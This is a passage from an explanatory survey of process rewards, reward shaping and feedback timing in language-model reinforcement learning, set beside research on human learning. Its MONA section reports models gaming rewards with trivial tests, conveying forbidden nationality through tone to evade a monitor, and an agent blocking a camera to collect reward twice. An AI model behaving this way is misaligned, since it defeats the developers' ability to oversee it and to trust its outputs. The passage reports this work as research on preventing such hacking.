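$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 1, the bonuses over an attempt with $T$ moves add up to

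$$[\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The intermediate potentials cancel, so the total bonus depends only on where the agent starts and finishes. The designer sets the potential of every final situation to zero, which makes the total the same for every completed attempt. The bonus therefore can't change which policy is best. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position, so a move back loses an extra 3 points. A round trip loses 2 points, just as it would without the bonus.

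The rewards for progress described earlier work for the same reason, with the chance of success as the potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows something about how the environment works or gives rewards. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states this converse with its qualifications. The theorem allows individual steps in a loop to earn a bonus, as long as looping can't raise the total.

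Many natural step rewards, such as a fixed bonus for each acceptable step, fail this condition. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that such repeated bonuses can favour longer attempts or delayed endings. Padded solutions, like the bicycle's circles, collect step rewards without getting closer to the goal.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, repeated the bicycle mistake on purpose. Their agent had to cross a small grid to reach a goal. It earned a bonus for moving closer to the goal but was not penalized for moving away. None of the 20 agents trained this way learned the task. By their calculation, moving back and forth between two squares earned about as much reward as reaching the goal. The agents started with no skill to lose, so this is a failure to learn rather than absolute harm.

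They also found that a proper potential-based bonus can hinder early learning. On some grids, stepping into lava ended the attempt. Their potential was negative far from the goal and zero once an attempt ended, so an agent halfway to the goal received about +0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about +0.12 for a step in the right direction. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or succeeds, so avoiding lava is still the best policy. But an agent early in training responds to the immediate reward. A potential based on straight-line distance led to more than twice as many early deaths in lava, while one based on the shortest route around the obstacles sped up learning on the same task.

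In language-model training, GRPO adds a further complication by normalising rewards. Suppose two answers to a problem are both right, one in three steps and the other in ten, and each raises the chance of success by 0.7 in total. An outcome reward would treat them equally. *DeepSeekMath*'s process version first subtracts the average step score, here 1.4/13 or about 0.11, from the score of every step, so the three-step answer loses 0.32 in total and the ten-step answer loses 1.08. The first step of the short answer therefore gets a positive advantage and the first step of the long answer a negative one. The potentials cancelled before normalisation, but subtracting the average at every step makes the total depend on the number of steps.

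When Cheng and colleagues subtracted an average per step, their model learned to write its whole answer as a single step. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models that use tools, also defines its step signal as a difference in potential. It treats the 1999 theorem as support for this form but not as a guarantee, partly because of GRPO's normalisation.

### Judging a step is harder than checking an answer

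Even a well-designed formula depends on accurate scores. Rahman and colleagues marked 788 steps in 75 solutions by hand, without seeing the labels from their automatic methods. A language model that checked each solution once matched their marks on 76% of the steps. Taking a majority vote on each step over 16 checks raised agreement to 89%.

Small error rates add up over a solution. If errors were independent, a judge that is right about 89% of steps would mark every step of a ten-step solution correctly 31% of the time. A judge that is right about 76% of steps would do so 6% of the time. Real errors probably cluster in difficult solutions, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

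Giving the judge the reference answer doesn't necessarily help. Rahman and colleagues found that a judge with the reference answer tended to approve flawed steps when the final answer was right and reject sound ones when it was wrong. This made its step labels more like outcome labels, and PRMs trained on them did slightly worse at finding errors than PRMs trained on the majority votes.

The minimum rule is particularly sensitive to false alarms. If a judge wrongly gives a very low score to 5% of good steps, a flawless ten-step solution has a 40% chance of containing at least one such score, which then determines the value of the whole solution. Summing the scores would dilute the error, but it encourages padding, so a developer has to choose which problem to accept.

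This may help explain why an early experiment got such different results from PURE. In *Let's Reinforce Step by Step*, Pan, Lialin and colleagues (2023) trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters using reward models with only 300 million. Compared with the fine-tuned model they started with, training with the PRM improved accuracy on GSM8K by up to 33% but reduced it on the harder MATH problems. A reward model that judged whole solutions improved accuracy on MATH by up to 18% but didn't help on GSM8K.

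How Pan and colleagues combined the step scores made a large difference. Using only the highest score worked best on GSM8K, while using the lowest or the average hurt performance. They suggest their PRM may have been too weak for complex mathematics. A weak PRM would make the lowest score especially unreliable. Cheng and colleagues' PRM was more than twenty times larger.

The 2023 experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Some versions of the model solved under 3% of the problems, so a large relative change could mean only a few more right answers. The experiment also didn't test localisation during training. Whichever rule Pan and colleagues used, they combined the step scores into one reward at the end of the answer, which didn't indicate which step had earned it.

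The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an influential reasoning model released in 2025, also gave up on PRMs. Cheng and colleagues report that the DeepSeek-R1 paper lists PRMs among its unsuccessful attempts, and they cite it on the danger of reward hacking. PURE's results suggest that this decision was reasonable given the methods of the time, but didn't prove that step-level rewards can't work. Using them carries another risk, since penalising a model's visible reasoning can make that reasoning less informative to the people overseeing the model.

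Judges also seem to be least reliable on hard problems, where they would be most useful. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) compared a PRM's scores with the correctness of the final answers on three sets of problems. The scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH, but on a harder set, DAPO-MATH, many correct solutions got low scores. On about 80% of the DAPO-MATH problems, every answer sampled from the paper's two untrained models was wrong, and outcome rewards alone teach a model nothing from such a group of answers.

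### Using step scores only when every answer is wrong

Agrawal and colleagues propose VeriGate, which uses the answer checker's results to determine when to train with the PRM. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, VeriGate uses ordinary GRPO without the PRM. If every answer is right, it makes no reward-based update. If every answer is wrong, it adds up the PRM's step scores from each step to the end and compares these totals across the group.

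They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MATH and tested it on six mathematics benchmarks. These averages are calculated from the scores in the paper.

| Training reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| PRM scores multiplied into one reward per answer | 10.0% |
| The same, but only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
| Step-level PRM scores on every problem | 21.7% |
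| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Without the gate, both ways of using the PRM did worse than outcome rewards. The multiplied scores probably also made the model worse than it was before training. The model trained on them got 31% on GSM8K, compared with 71% after outcome training. The main results don't include the untrained model, but it must have scored higher than 31% unless outcome training added about 40 points.

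The gate helped much more than scoring each step separately. It raised the score for multiplied rewards by almost 17 points. With the gate in place, replacing one PRM score per answer with step-level scores added only about one point.

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves on GRPO by about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the relative improvements on each benchmark, which gives a lot of weight to benchmarks with low scores. The average score rose by 3.0 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger one. About 70% of the smaller model's gain came from AMC, where its score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%.

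VeriGate provably ignores any change that shifts or rescales all the PRM-based totals for a problem equally, so a stylistic trick that adds the same amount to every total earns no extra reward. The proof doesn't cover padding, which changes only one answer. If two wrong answers have three and six steps, all rated 0.5, the totals for their first steps are 1.5 and 3.0, so VeriGate favours the opening of the longer answer. The gate limits how often this can happen but doesn't remove the incentive to pad.

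Some evidence indicates that VeriGate reduces reward hacking. Agrawal and colleagues scored answers with two PRMs, one used in training and one that wasn't. The model trained on multiplied scores averaged 0.51 on the first PRM but only 0.03 on the second, which suggests that it had learned the first PRM's quirks. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14. But both models got under 2% of final answers right, so the apparent improvement in reasoning depends on the second PRM's scores being accurate.

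Developers might still want an imperfect judge for problems where the answer check almost never finds a right answer. In a separate experiment, Agrawal and colleagues trained the smaller model only on 2,969 MATH problems for which every sampled answer was still wrong after one round of GRPO. The model then averaged 14.9% on the six benchmarks with outcome rewards, 23.4% with multiplied PRM scores and 24.7% with VeriGate. The multiplied scores were far better than outcome rewards here, although they had done a lot of damage when they replaced a working answer check.

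## When the correction arrives: timing, frequency and withdrawal

VeriGate stops using step scores on a problem once the model can sometimes solve it, so it controls when the model gets detailed feedback as well as how detailed that feedback is. Researchers can vary the delay before feedback, its frequency, and the stage of learning at which the learner has to manage without it. A typing instructor, for example, can mention the thumb at once or the next morning, comment on every page or every tenth page, and stop after the typist's first week or carry on all year.

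### Immediate and delayed feedback

Kulik and Kulik (1988) pooled 53 studies of feedback timing in verbal learning. They found that immediate feedback usually worked better in studies with real classroom quizzes, while delayed feedback usually worked better in experiments in which people learned the content of a test. Smith and Kimball (2010), in *Learning from Feedback*, report that delayed feedback worked better in seven of eight such experiments. In studies with multiple-choice tests, delays as short as 15 seconds and as long as four days have helped.

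Smith and Kimball attribute the benefit of delayed feedback to spacing. A learner who sees the answer a day later encounters the material twice, and people usually remember more from two encounters spaced apart than from two close together. On this account, delay helps because it adds a review session, regardless of the correction's content.

The largest classroom test found no general advantage for immediate or delayed feedback. Emily Fyfe, who also ran the experiments on children's mathematics, worked with instructors at five universities. Campus Technology's *Indiana U Researchers Create New Model for Studying Student Learning at Scale* (2021) reports a sample of more than 2,000 students in 38 courses across 17 disciplines. Within each class, the researchers randomly varied whether students received feedback on assignments immediately or after a few days, then compared their performance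 on later assessments. *ManyClasses 1* (Fyfe and colleagues, 2021) estimates the effect of timing at 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.05. None of 40 class and student characteristics credibly changed the effect, though there were hints that delay may help modestly in kinds of class that the study undersampled.

Single experiments can give very different results. The Learning Scientists, a group that explains research on learning, describe one in which students who received delayed feedback scored about 8% higher on exams that asked them to solve new problems. These students disliked the delay, and some thought it had hurt their learning. When the exam date is fixed, delayed feedback comes closer to the exam, so higher scores may partly reflect fresher memories.

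### Frequent feedback as a crutch

Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 data leave it unclear whether more frequent feedback works better. Across all the effects that remained after their exclusions, more frequent feedback was correlated with larger benefits. But the average effect was 0.32 in the quarter with the most frequent feedback and 0.39 in the quarter with the least. The two results can differ because the second uses only the extremes. Kluger and DeNisi call the reversal a possible artifact, and the difference of 0.07 is tiny compared with the spread of their results.

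Researchers who study movement have a more definite theory, the guidance hypothesis, which Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter proposed in 1984. It predicts that feedback after every attempt improves performance during practice but weakens later performance without feedback, because learners come to depend on it. A golfer who hears after every putt how far she missed can correct the next one without learning to judge the distance herself. If the hypothesis is right, the group that performs better in practice should perform worse a day later. Researchers call this a reversal effect, and textbooks teach it as a basic principle.

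The evidence that reducing feedback frequency affects motor learning is weak. *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance* (McKay, Hussien and colleagues, 2021) pooled 75 effects from 61 papers with 2,228 participants. Reducing the frequency of feedback had no significant effect during practice, soon afterwards or at a delayed test, and the effect did not change significantly between those times.

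These experiments were too small to show that frequency is irrelevant. They average about 30 people per effect, or 15 in each group. An experiment of that size would detect a true difference of half a standard deviation only about a quarter of the time. A related analysis, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, could calculate effects for only 37 studies because most eligible articles had missing data. Less frequent feedback had an average advantage of 0.06 at immediate tests and 0.21 at delayed ones. The difference is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but chance could easily produce it ($p$ = 0.47).

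An earlier meta-analysis by Marschall, Bund and Wiemeyer (2007) found the reversal only under particular conditions, including certain laboratory tasks and extensive practice. They concluded, more modestly, that instructors needn't comment on every attempt. *Autonomy support and reduced feedback frequency have trivial effects on learning*, a golf-putting experiment, is consistent with this. People may lose little when feedback is less frequent, but there is no good evidence that frequent feedback generally leaves them worse at the task.

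### What delay means for a model

In GRPO, the model finishes every answer in a group before the optimiser changes any parameters, even with process rewards, which score each step. If a judge marks the third line of an algebra solution wrong, the model has usually already written the fourth, and the mark has no effect until the update. A step-level reward therefore locates the error more precisely than a reward for the whole answer, but it doesn't change the model any sooner. A tutor who interrupts a learner at line 3 locates the error and also corrects it before the learner writes line 4, so studies of immediate feedback in people are a poor guide to what step-level rewards will do.

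The training program also stores every token the model wrote and computes the update from that record, so a delay doesn't erase what the model did. A student who gets her algebra back days later, by contrast, may not remember why she subtracted 10. The closest equivalent to a late correction in training is a stale one, applied when the policy has changed since it wrote the answer. GRPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it, and limits how far the update can go.

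For a similar reason, the guidance hypothesis doesn't fit rewards well. The golfer can use the last error to adjust the next putt, but a model's reward is never in its context while it is writing. The model can come to depend only on help that is in its context, such as a hint.

### Judging a step before its consequences

A judge who waits before scoring a step can use more information. A teacher, for example, can mark a line of algebra as sensible when she reads it, or wait to see whether the solution comes out. But if the final result is a faulty measure of what the developer wants, a judge who waits for it brings that fault into the score of every earlier step.

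Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, studied this problem at Google DeepMind. They were concerned with multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action earns nothing improper by itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans because it trains each action on the rewards that follow it:

$$r_i + \gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots$$

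MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, trains each action only on

$$r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful.

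In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Suppose thorough tests and trivial ones both earn 1, and the model's code then passes half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. The totals are 1.5 and 2, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests. Under MONA both kinds of test earn 1, so the model has no reason to make its tests easier. (It has no reason to make them more thorough either.)

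Ordinary training produced simple tests and high measured rewards, but the code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA produced lower measured rewards but code that did better on the held-back tests. Both methods used the same scores at the same level of detail, so the improvement came from not using the second step's reward to train the first. *DeepSeekMath*'s summing rule does use rewards from later steps to train earlier ones.

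The experiment can't show whether ordinary training left the model worse than it started, because the starting point was artificially low. The researchers told the model that it was a "bad programmer" who should write an incorrect solution, which gave training room to improve it. The held-back tests therefore show only that ordinary training did worse than MONA.

The second experiment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to lend. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

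Ordinary training produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor but scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. When a teacher was Welsh, the summary described her finances favourably, but when the researchers changed her nationality to English and kept her figures the same, it described her low spare income as a concern. Changing applicants' nationalities greatly reduced this model's score but made no difference to the model trained with MONA, which scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information.

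The monitor probably didn't cause the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still conveyed nationality through tone. They suspect the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training.

### What foresight costs

Almost by definition, MONA performs somewhat worse by ordinary training's measure, because it doesn't optimise the total reward. It also misses good plans that the overseer can't recognise. In the second game of AlphaGo's Go match against Lee Sedol, the program's 37th move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer scoring moves by foresight would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, since developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring.

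The researchers used a small simulated world to vary the quality of the overseer's foresight. An agent had to push a box into a hole while a camera watched, and the attempt ended when the camera saw a box go in. An agent that blocked the camera could push in two boxes and collect the reward twice. With accurate foresight, an agent trained on one step at a time did the task properly, while agents trained on many steps learned to block the camera. When the researchers added errors to the foresight, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to do well. Even with large errors, some intermediate number of steps gave good performance without the hack, but a developer would have to find that number without being able to see clearly when the agent was hacking.

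Hacking returned when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen model decide from each rewritten application and used the result to score the rewriting. The model in training again learned to signal nationality, this time to the frozen model.

This result is relevant to the rewards for progress that Setlur and colleagues used, which also depend on what happens when a policy continues from each step. That dependence is mostly harmless in mathematics, because a correct final answer is close to what the developer wants. But in the loan task, the final score rewarded information the developer had forbidden, so the step rewards based on that score had the same fault.

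Foresight doesn't help when a single action is enough to cheat, as when a model writes code that just returns the answers needed to pass its tests. For sycophancy, where a chatbot tells users what they want to hear, Liang and colleagues proposed showing the evaluator a simulation of the advice's consequences, because bad advice can sound good at first. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this addresses a single-step problem but warn that it makes multi-step problems more likely. Whether a judge should wait for the outcome therefore depends on whether the judge's expectations or the final measurement is easier to manipulate.

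### Hints that fade

In Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 data, feedback on novel tasks hurt performance over short durations and helped over long ones. This suggests that the effect of feedback may depend on the stage of learning. Feedback on an unfamiliar task could therefore do harm in a one-hour experiment but help in a month-long course. Kluger and DeNisi compared durations but did not test what happens when feedback stops.

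Model developers have tested that more directly, with hints. In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) borrowed scaffolding from educational psychology, the idea that teachers should support learners early and withdraw the support as they improve. Their method, RuscaRL, uses rubrics, which are checklists with points for each criterion. An answer introducing reinforcement learning might earn six points for explaining agents, environments and rewards, and lose seven for confusing environment and reward.

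The rubric always determines the reward. Early in training, part of it also appears in the prompt as a hint. Within each group of answers, the first gets the most criteria and the last gets none, which keeps the answers varied. The share of hints then falls as training proceeds:

$$\lambda(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{125\,(t-0.2)}}$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. The share is 92% when training is 18% complete, 50% at 20% and 8% at 22%. The hints stop abruptly rather than gradually, and the model works without them for more than three quarters of training.

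The table compares this method with training on rubric scores alone and with MeRF, which keeps the whole rubric in every training prompt. HealthBench-500 contains open-ended medical tasks, and MedQA contains multiple-choice medical questions. The "instruct" model had already learned to follow instructions, unlike the base model.

| Training | HealthBench-500, instruct | MedQA, instruct | HealthBench-500, base | MedQA, base |
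|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4 | 61.8 | 8.5 | 55.3 |
| Rubric scores, no hints | 52.0 | 62.3 | 42.0 | 48.2 |
| Rubric scores, constant hints | 36.8 | 57.9 | 21.7 | 60.3 |
| Rubric scores, fading hints | 56.4 | 63.5 | 46.3 | 58.2 |

On HealthBench-500, both models scored much lower after training with constant hints than after training without hints. The guidance hypothesis would predict this for a learner that practises with help and is tested without it. On MedQA, constant hints left the instruct model 3.9 points below its untrained score. But they raised the base model's score by 5 points, while training without hints lowered it by 7.1. MedQA also differs from the open-ended training tasks, so the HealthBench results are better evidence that constant hints impair learning.

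RuscaRL did much worse in a later comparison. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reran it on two Qwen3 models with the settings its developers had reported as best. Across eight benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 57.1 untrained, 67.2 after training on rubric scores alone and 58.9 after RuscaRL. Its creative-writing score fell from 64.9 to 42.8. Settings that suited the original models may have suited these badly, but fading the hints doesn't guarantee that a model will do well without them.

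Hou and colleagues blame the way RuscaRL mixes answers written with and without hints in one group. Suppose two answers written without hints score 0.4 and 0.5, and two written with hints score 0.8 and 0.9. The group's mean is 0.65, so GRPO gives the two answers without hints negative advantages, about −1.2 and −0.7, and training discourages both. In a group of their own, the better of the two would have an advantage of +1, and training would encourage it.

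Their own method, RISE-RL, keeps answers written with hints separate from those written without them. It finds the criteria that the model's unaided answers miss most often, weighted by importance, and adds only those as hints to a second prompt. It discards any hinted answer that scores no better than the unaided average. A separate part of the loss then trains the model to produce the remaining hinted answers from the original prompt, with most weight on tokens it would otherwise be unlikely to write. The researchers used a preliminary run to choose when to stop the hints, at the point where they no longer raised the reward much.

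RISE-RL averaged 70.5 with the larger model, 3.3 points above training on rubric scores alone. With the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.3 points. These gains can't be attributed to the timing of the withdrawal, because the method changes which hints the model gets, which answers it learns from and how the loss combines them.

Other developers also withdraw hints on a schedule. *LANG* (2026) trains models to reason in several languages by giving them the opening of a worked solution. The share it reveals follows a cosine curve, falling from the whole solution at the start of the hint period to half at the midpoint and about 15% at the three-quarter mark. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) puts hints at the steps where a model struggles most and withdraws them on a fixed schedule. It notes that adjusting the schedule to the model's progress, as Du and colleagues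 did with the information they showed a teacher copy, might work better but would require constantly testing the model's abilities.

### Timing or amount?

A model whose hints stop early also gets fewer hints. Zhou and colleagues compared several schedules within RuscaRL and found that keeping the hints constant did much worse than stopping them early, and that reducing them linearly also did worse. But averaged over training, the constant schedule supplies about five times as many hints as the early-stopping one, and the linear schedule about two and a half times as many. The results could mean that early hints are better than late ones, or just that fewer hints are better than more.

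Moving the switch-off point changes the total amount of feedback as well as its timing, because doubling the length of the hint period roughly doubles the amount of feedback. Process rewards that decay during training, such as one that Zhao, Cao and Hu tried with their video-editing agent, have the same problem. None of these experiments isolates the effect of timing.

Unlike hints, rewards also have a built-in form of withdrawal. Once every answer in a group satisfies a criterion, that criterion no longer affects their advantages. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write video scripts, tracked how often all eight answers earned full credit on the original criteria. More criteria reached that point as training went on, and the rise was steeper late in training. RARE replaces or revises the criteria that reach it.

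To test a revised rubric, *RARE* trained two copies of the model from the same checkpoint on the same data in the same order. One copy kept the old rubric and the other switched to the new one. The new rubric led to better scripts at all three checkpoints tested. This comparison isolates the effect of changing what the feedback measures. A developer could use a similar design to study timing, by giving two copies the same hints on the same problems, early in training for one copy and late for the other.

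## One experiment with feedback per task, per turn and per token

The video-editing study by Zhao, Cao and Hu doesn't isolate timing either, but it varies localisation, elaboration and withdrawal with one model and one set of tasks. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model that reads text and images, to edit film trailers. They built four types of task from 49 films and their released trailers:

- **Content Selection:** choose the right shots from 21 to 36 candidates.
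- **Narrative Sequencing:** put shuffled shots in order.
- **Rough Cut:** choose where each shot starts and ends.
- **Fine Cut:** add dialogue, music and transitions, then render the video.

Each version of the model trained for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 of the films. The researchers then tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from the other six films and averaged the scores, which run from 0 to 1. A formula scores the first two task types by comparing the answer with the real trailer. Rough Cut scores combine a formula with a rating from a judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut scores come from that judge alone.

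The coarsest feedback was GRPO with an outcome reward. For turn-level feedback, a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each turn three times as +1, 0 or −1. The researchers averaged those scores, compared them with the scores for the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, and added the result to the outcome advantage:

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}$$

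Suppose an attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.6 and λ, the weight on process rewards, is 0.5. A good turn with a process advantage of +1.5 then has a combined advantage of −0.6 + 0.5 × 1.5 = +0.15, so training reinforces it even though the attempt went badly. In one run λ stayed at 0.5, and in another it fell to zero between updates 20 and 30.

Two further runs used self-distillation. In one, the teacher saw the reference answer. In the other, it saw a suggestion for the next action, which Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote for each turn.

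| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process reward | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decayed process reward | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |
| Self-distillation, reference answers | 0.606 | 0.267 | 0.219 | 0.162 | 0.277 |
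| Self-distillation, turn-level suggestions | 0.129 | 0.063 | 0.032 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

With the fixed process reward, the model improved overall, but by less than half as much as it did with outcome rewards alone. It fell well below its untrained score on Content Selection but beat outcome-only training on Fine Cut. Turn-level suggestions made the model worse than it was before training on every task type, while reference answers left its performance roughly unchanged.

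The decayed process reward had the best overall score, but nearly nine tenths of its lead over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. It was slightly behind on Content Selection and Rough Cut.

### Looking without finishing

After training with the fixed process reward, the model ran out of turns or text in 44.1% of its test attempts, compared with 0.3% after outcome-only training and 1.5% before any training. It made 166 tool calls per attempt, while the outcome-only model made 52. During training, its process reward kept rising, but its outcome reward fell after update 30. The model had learned to keep gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to an edit.

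The judge's rules are a more likely explanation for this than summing, which explained the collapse that Cheng and colleagues found. Here a turn's advantage doesn't include the scores of later turns, so summing can't be the cause. Under the judge's rules, a turn that uncovers useful information earns +1, while a routine file operation earns 0. Suppose that at turn 30, seven of eight attempts are still inspecting footage and earn +1, and the eighth writes its answer file and earns 0. The eighth gets a process advantage of about −2.5, or −1.2 after weighting. Training would encourage it to finish at that point only if its outcome were more than 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. This is a conjecture, since the judge might count some answer files as real progress.

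The rules also made repetition hard to punish. The judge could penalise redundant work only if the model ran exactly the same command on three consecutive turns and got the same result. A model that asked for slightly different frames each time would have avoided the penalty.

The harm on Content Selection may therefore come more from failing to finish than from choosing the wrong shots. The score of 0.482 is about what a model would get by selecting every candidate (0.478), but an attempt without a valid answer file scores zero. If 44% of the Content Selection attempts had scored zero this way, the rest would have averaged about 0.86, better than with outcome-only training. The real share could be much lower, because an attempt that runs out of turns can still score if it has already produced a valid file. Zhao, Cao and Hu don't report separate scores for the attempts that finished.

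The decayed run gives the clearest evidence that the later process rewards did the damage. It started from the fixed run's checkpoint at update 20, and from then on the researchers changed only the weight on process rewards. The share of attempts that ran out of budget ended at 6.2%, compared with 44.1% in the fixed run. The model still kept most of the habits that process rewards had taught it. It looked at more frames than it did after outcome-only training (130 per attempt, compared with 84) and wrote longer reasoning.

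### Why Fine Cut was different

Zhao, Cao and Hu suggest that turn-level credit helped most on Fine Cut because good and bad turns were more mixed there. They had the process judge label every turn in one set of the untrained model's attempts, and measured mixing as

$$\frac{2\min(n_+,\,n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of good and bad turns. An attempt with ten of each scores 1, and an attempt with eighteen good turns and two bad ones scores 0.2. Fine Cut averaged 0.65, while the other types averaged between 0.30 and 0.39. The more mixed an attempt is, the more of its turns an outcome reward pushes in the wrong direction.

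The explanation is plausible, but Fine Cut differs from the other types in several ways. The untrained model took 87 turns on it, out of a maximum of 100, compared with 15 to 22 on the others. The fixed process reward shortened Fine Cut attempts slightly, to 85 turns, but lengthened Narrative Sequencing attempts from 15 turns to 85. The reward may have done no harm on Fine Cut because attempts there were already near the limit, which left little room to pad them.

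Fine Cut is also the only type scored entirely by a model. The process judge and the outcome judge are both Google Gemini models, so they may share preferences about editing. No human judge checked whether the higher Fine Cut scores reflected better trailers. Formulas scored Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, so shared preferences can't have helped process rewards on those tasks, where their only gain over outcome rewards was 0.052.

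### Suggestions that replaced reasoning

Self-distillation with turn-level suggestions cut the model's average reasoning per turn from 644 characters to 59. Its attempts shrank from 42 turns to 12, and the share in which it never looked at an image rose from 7% to 35%. None of the attempts ran out of budget after this training, whereas fixed process rewards had taught the model to keep looking at images without finishing.

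A teacher that already has a suggested action has less need to work out what to do, so its predictions probably favoured short reasoning. The student learned to skip the reasoning but had no suggestion to follow. Kim and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in mathematics. It is more serious for agents, because they act on their mistakes. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* describes a self-distilled agent that had to find the most frequently recommended artist in a music app. The agent declared the task complete before computing anything, then submitted a variable it had never assigned.

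The suggestions were also unusual as corrections, because Gemini wrote each one from what the student could see before the turn, without knowing what the student then did or how the attempt ended. They are closer to advice given in advance, and hardly count as feedback under Kluger and DeNisi's definition, since they contain no information about performance.

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested written feedback based on the student's own attempts. After each attempt, a copy of the model read the whole record and wrote a short diagnosis of what went wrong at each turn. When scoring a turn, the teacher saw only that turn's diagnosis, its immediate result and the final outcome. Other versions of the teacher saw a successful demonstration or just the immediate result, and all versions used the same distillation loss. The results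 are success rates on customer-service tasks for two sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 33.6% |
| Teacher saw a successful demonstration | 22.5% | 26.1% |
| Teacher saw the turn's immediate result | 30.4% | 34.5% |
| Teacher saw a diagnosis of the turn | 34.9% | 50.1% |
| GRPO, outcome only | 33.2% | 47.9% |

Demonstrations left both models worse than they started. Diagnoses did slightly better than GRPO while using an eighth as many attempts per task, even though about a third of them were wrong or empty, so they didn't have to be especially reliable. Token-level targets can evidently work well with turn-level text, and the collapse in the video-editing study is poor evidence against either.

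Liu and colleagues also converted the disagreement between teacher and student into a single reward for each turn. The smaller model reached 31.4% with this reward, compared with 34.9% when each token had its own target. Both methods used the same kind of diagnosis, so feedback per token seems to have helped more here than feedback per turn. However, the 31.4% comes from one run, and the training objective changed too.

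### A stronger push or worse advice?

The two self-distillation runs differed in the strength of the training signal as well as in what the teacher read. With turn-level suggestions, the average gap between teacher and student was about 15 times larger than with reference answers, and the average gradient was 14 times larger (1.177 compared with 0.084). The model might have collapsed because the training signal was too strong, regardless of what the suggestions contained.

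A gradient 14 times larger doesn't necessarily produce a step 14 times larger. Zhao, Cao and Hu capped gradients at 1.0, and the cap reduced 22 of the 50 updates in the suggestions run and none in the other run. Their optimiser, AdamW, also divides each parameter's gradient by a running average of its recent size, so the steps would have been almost the same size if every gradient had been 14 times larger. But a teacher that differs greatly from the student can keep pushing it in the same direction for longer, so the suggestions may still have moved the model much further from where it began. The published measurements don't include that distance.

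*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that how strongly feedback changes the model matters. Its agents also learned from turn-level hints through a teacher copy, but a judge wrote a hint only when a user's reply or a tool's output contained a real correction. Training combined the hints with rewards and capped the gap between teacher and student on each token. Without the cap, responses grew until half of them reached the length limit, compared with a fifth when the cap was used.

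Their hints also worked much better alongside rewards. With simulated users, the model took an average of 10.3 sessions to learn their preferences from both, 14.1 from rewards alone and 29.7 from hints alone. The self-distillation runs in the video-editing study had no reward to counteract a bad target, so its absence is another possible cause of the collapse.

### One run of each kind

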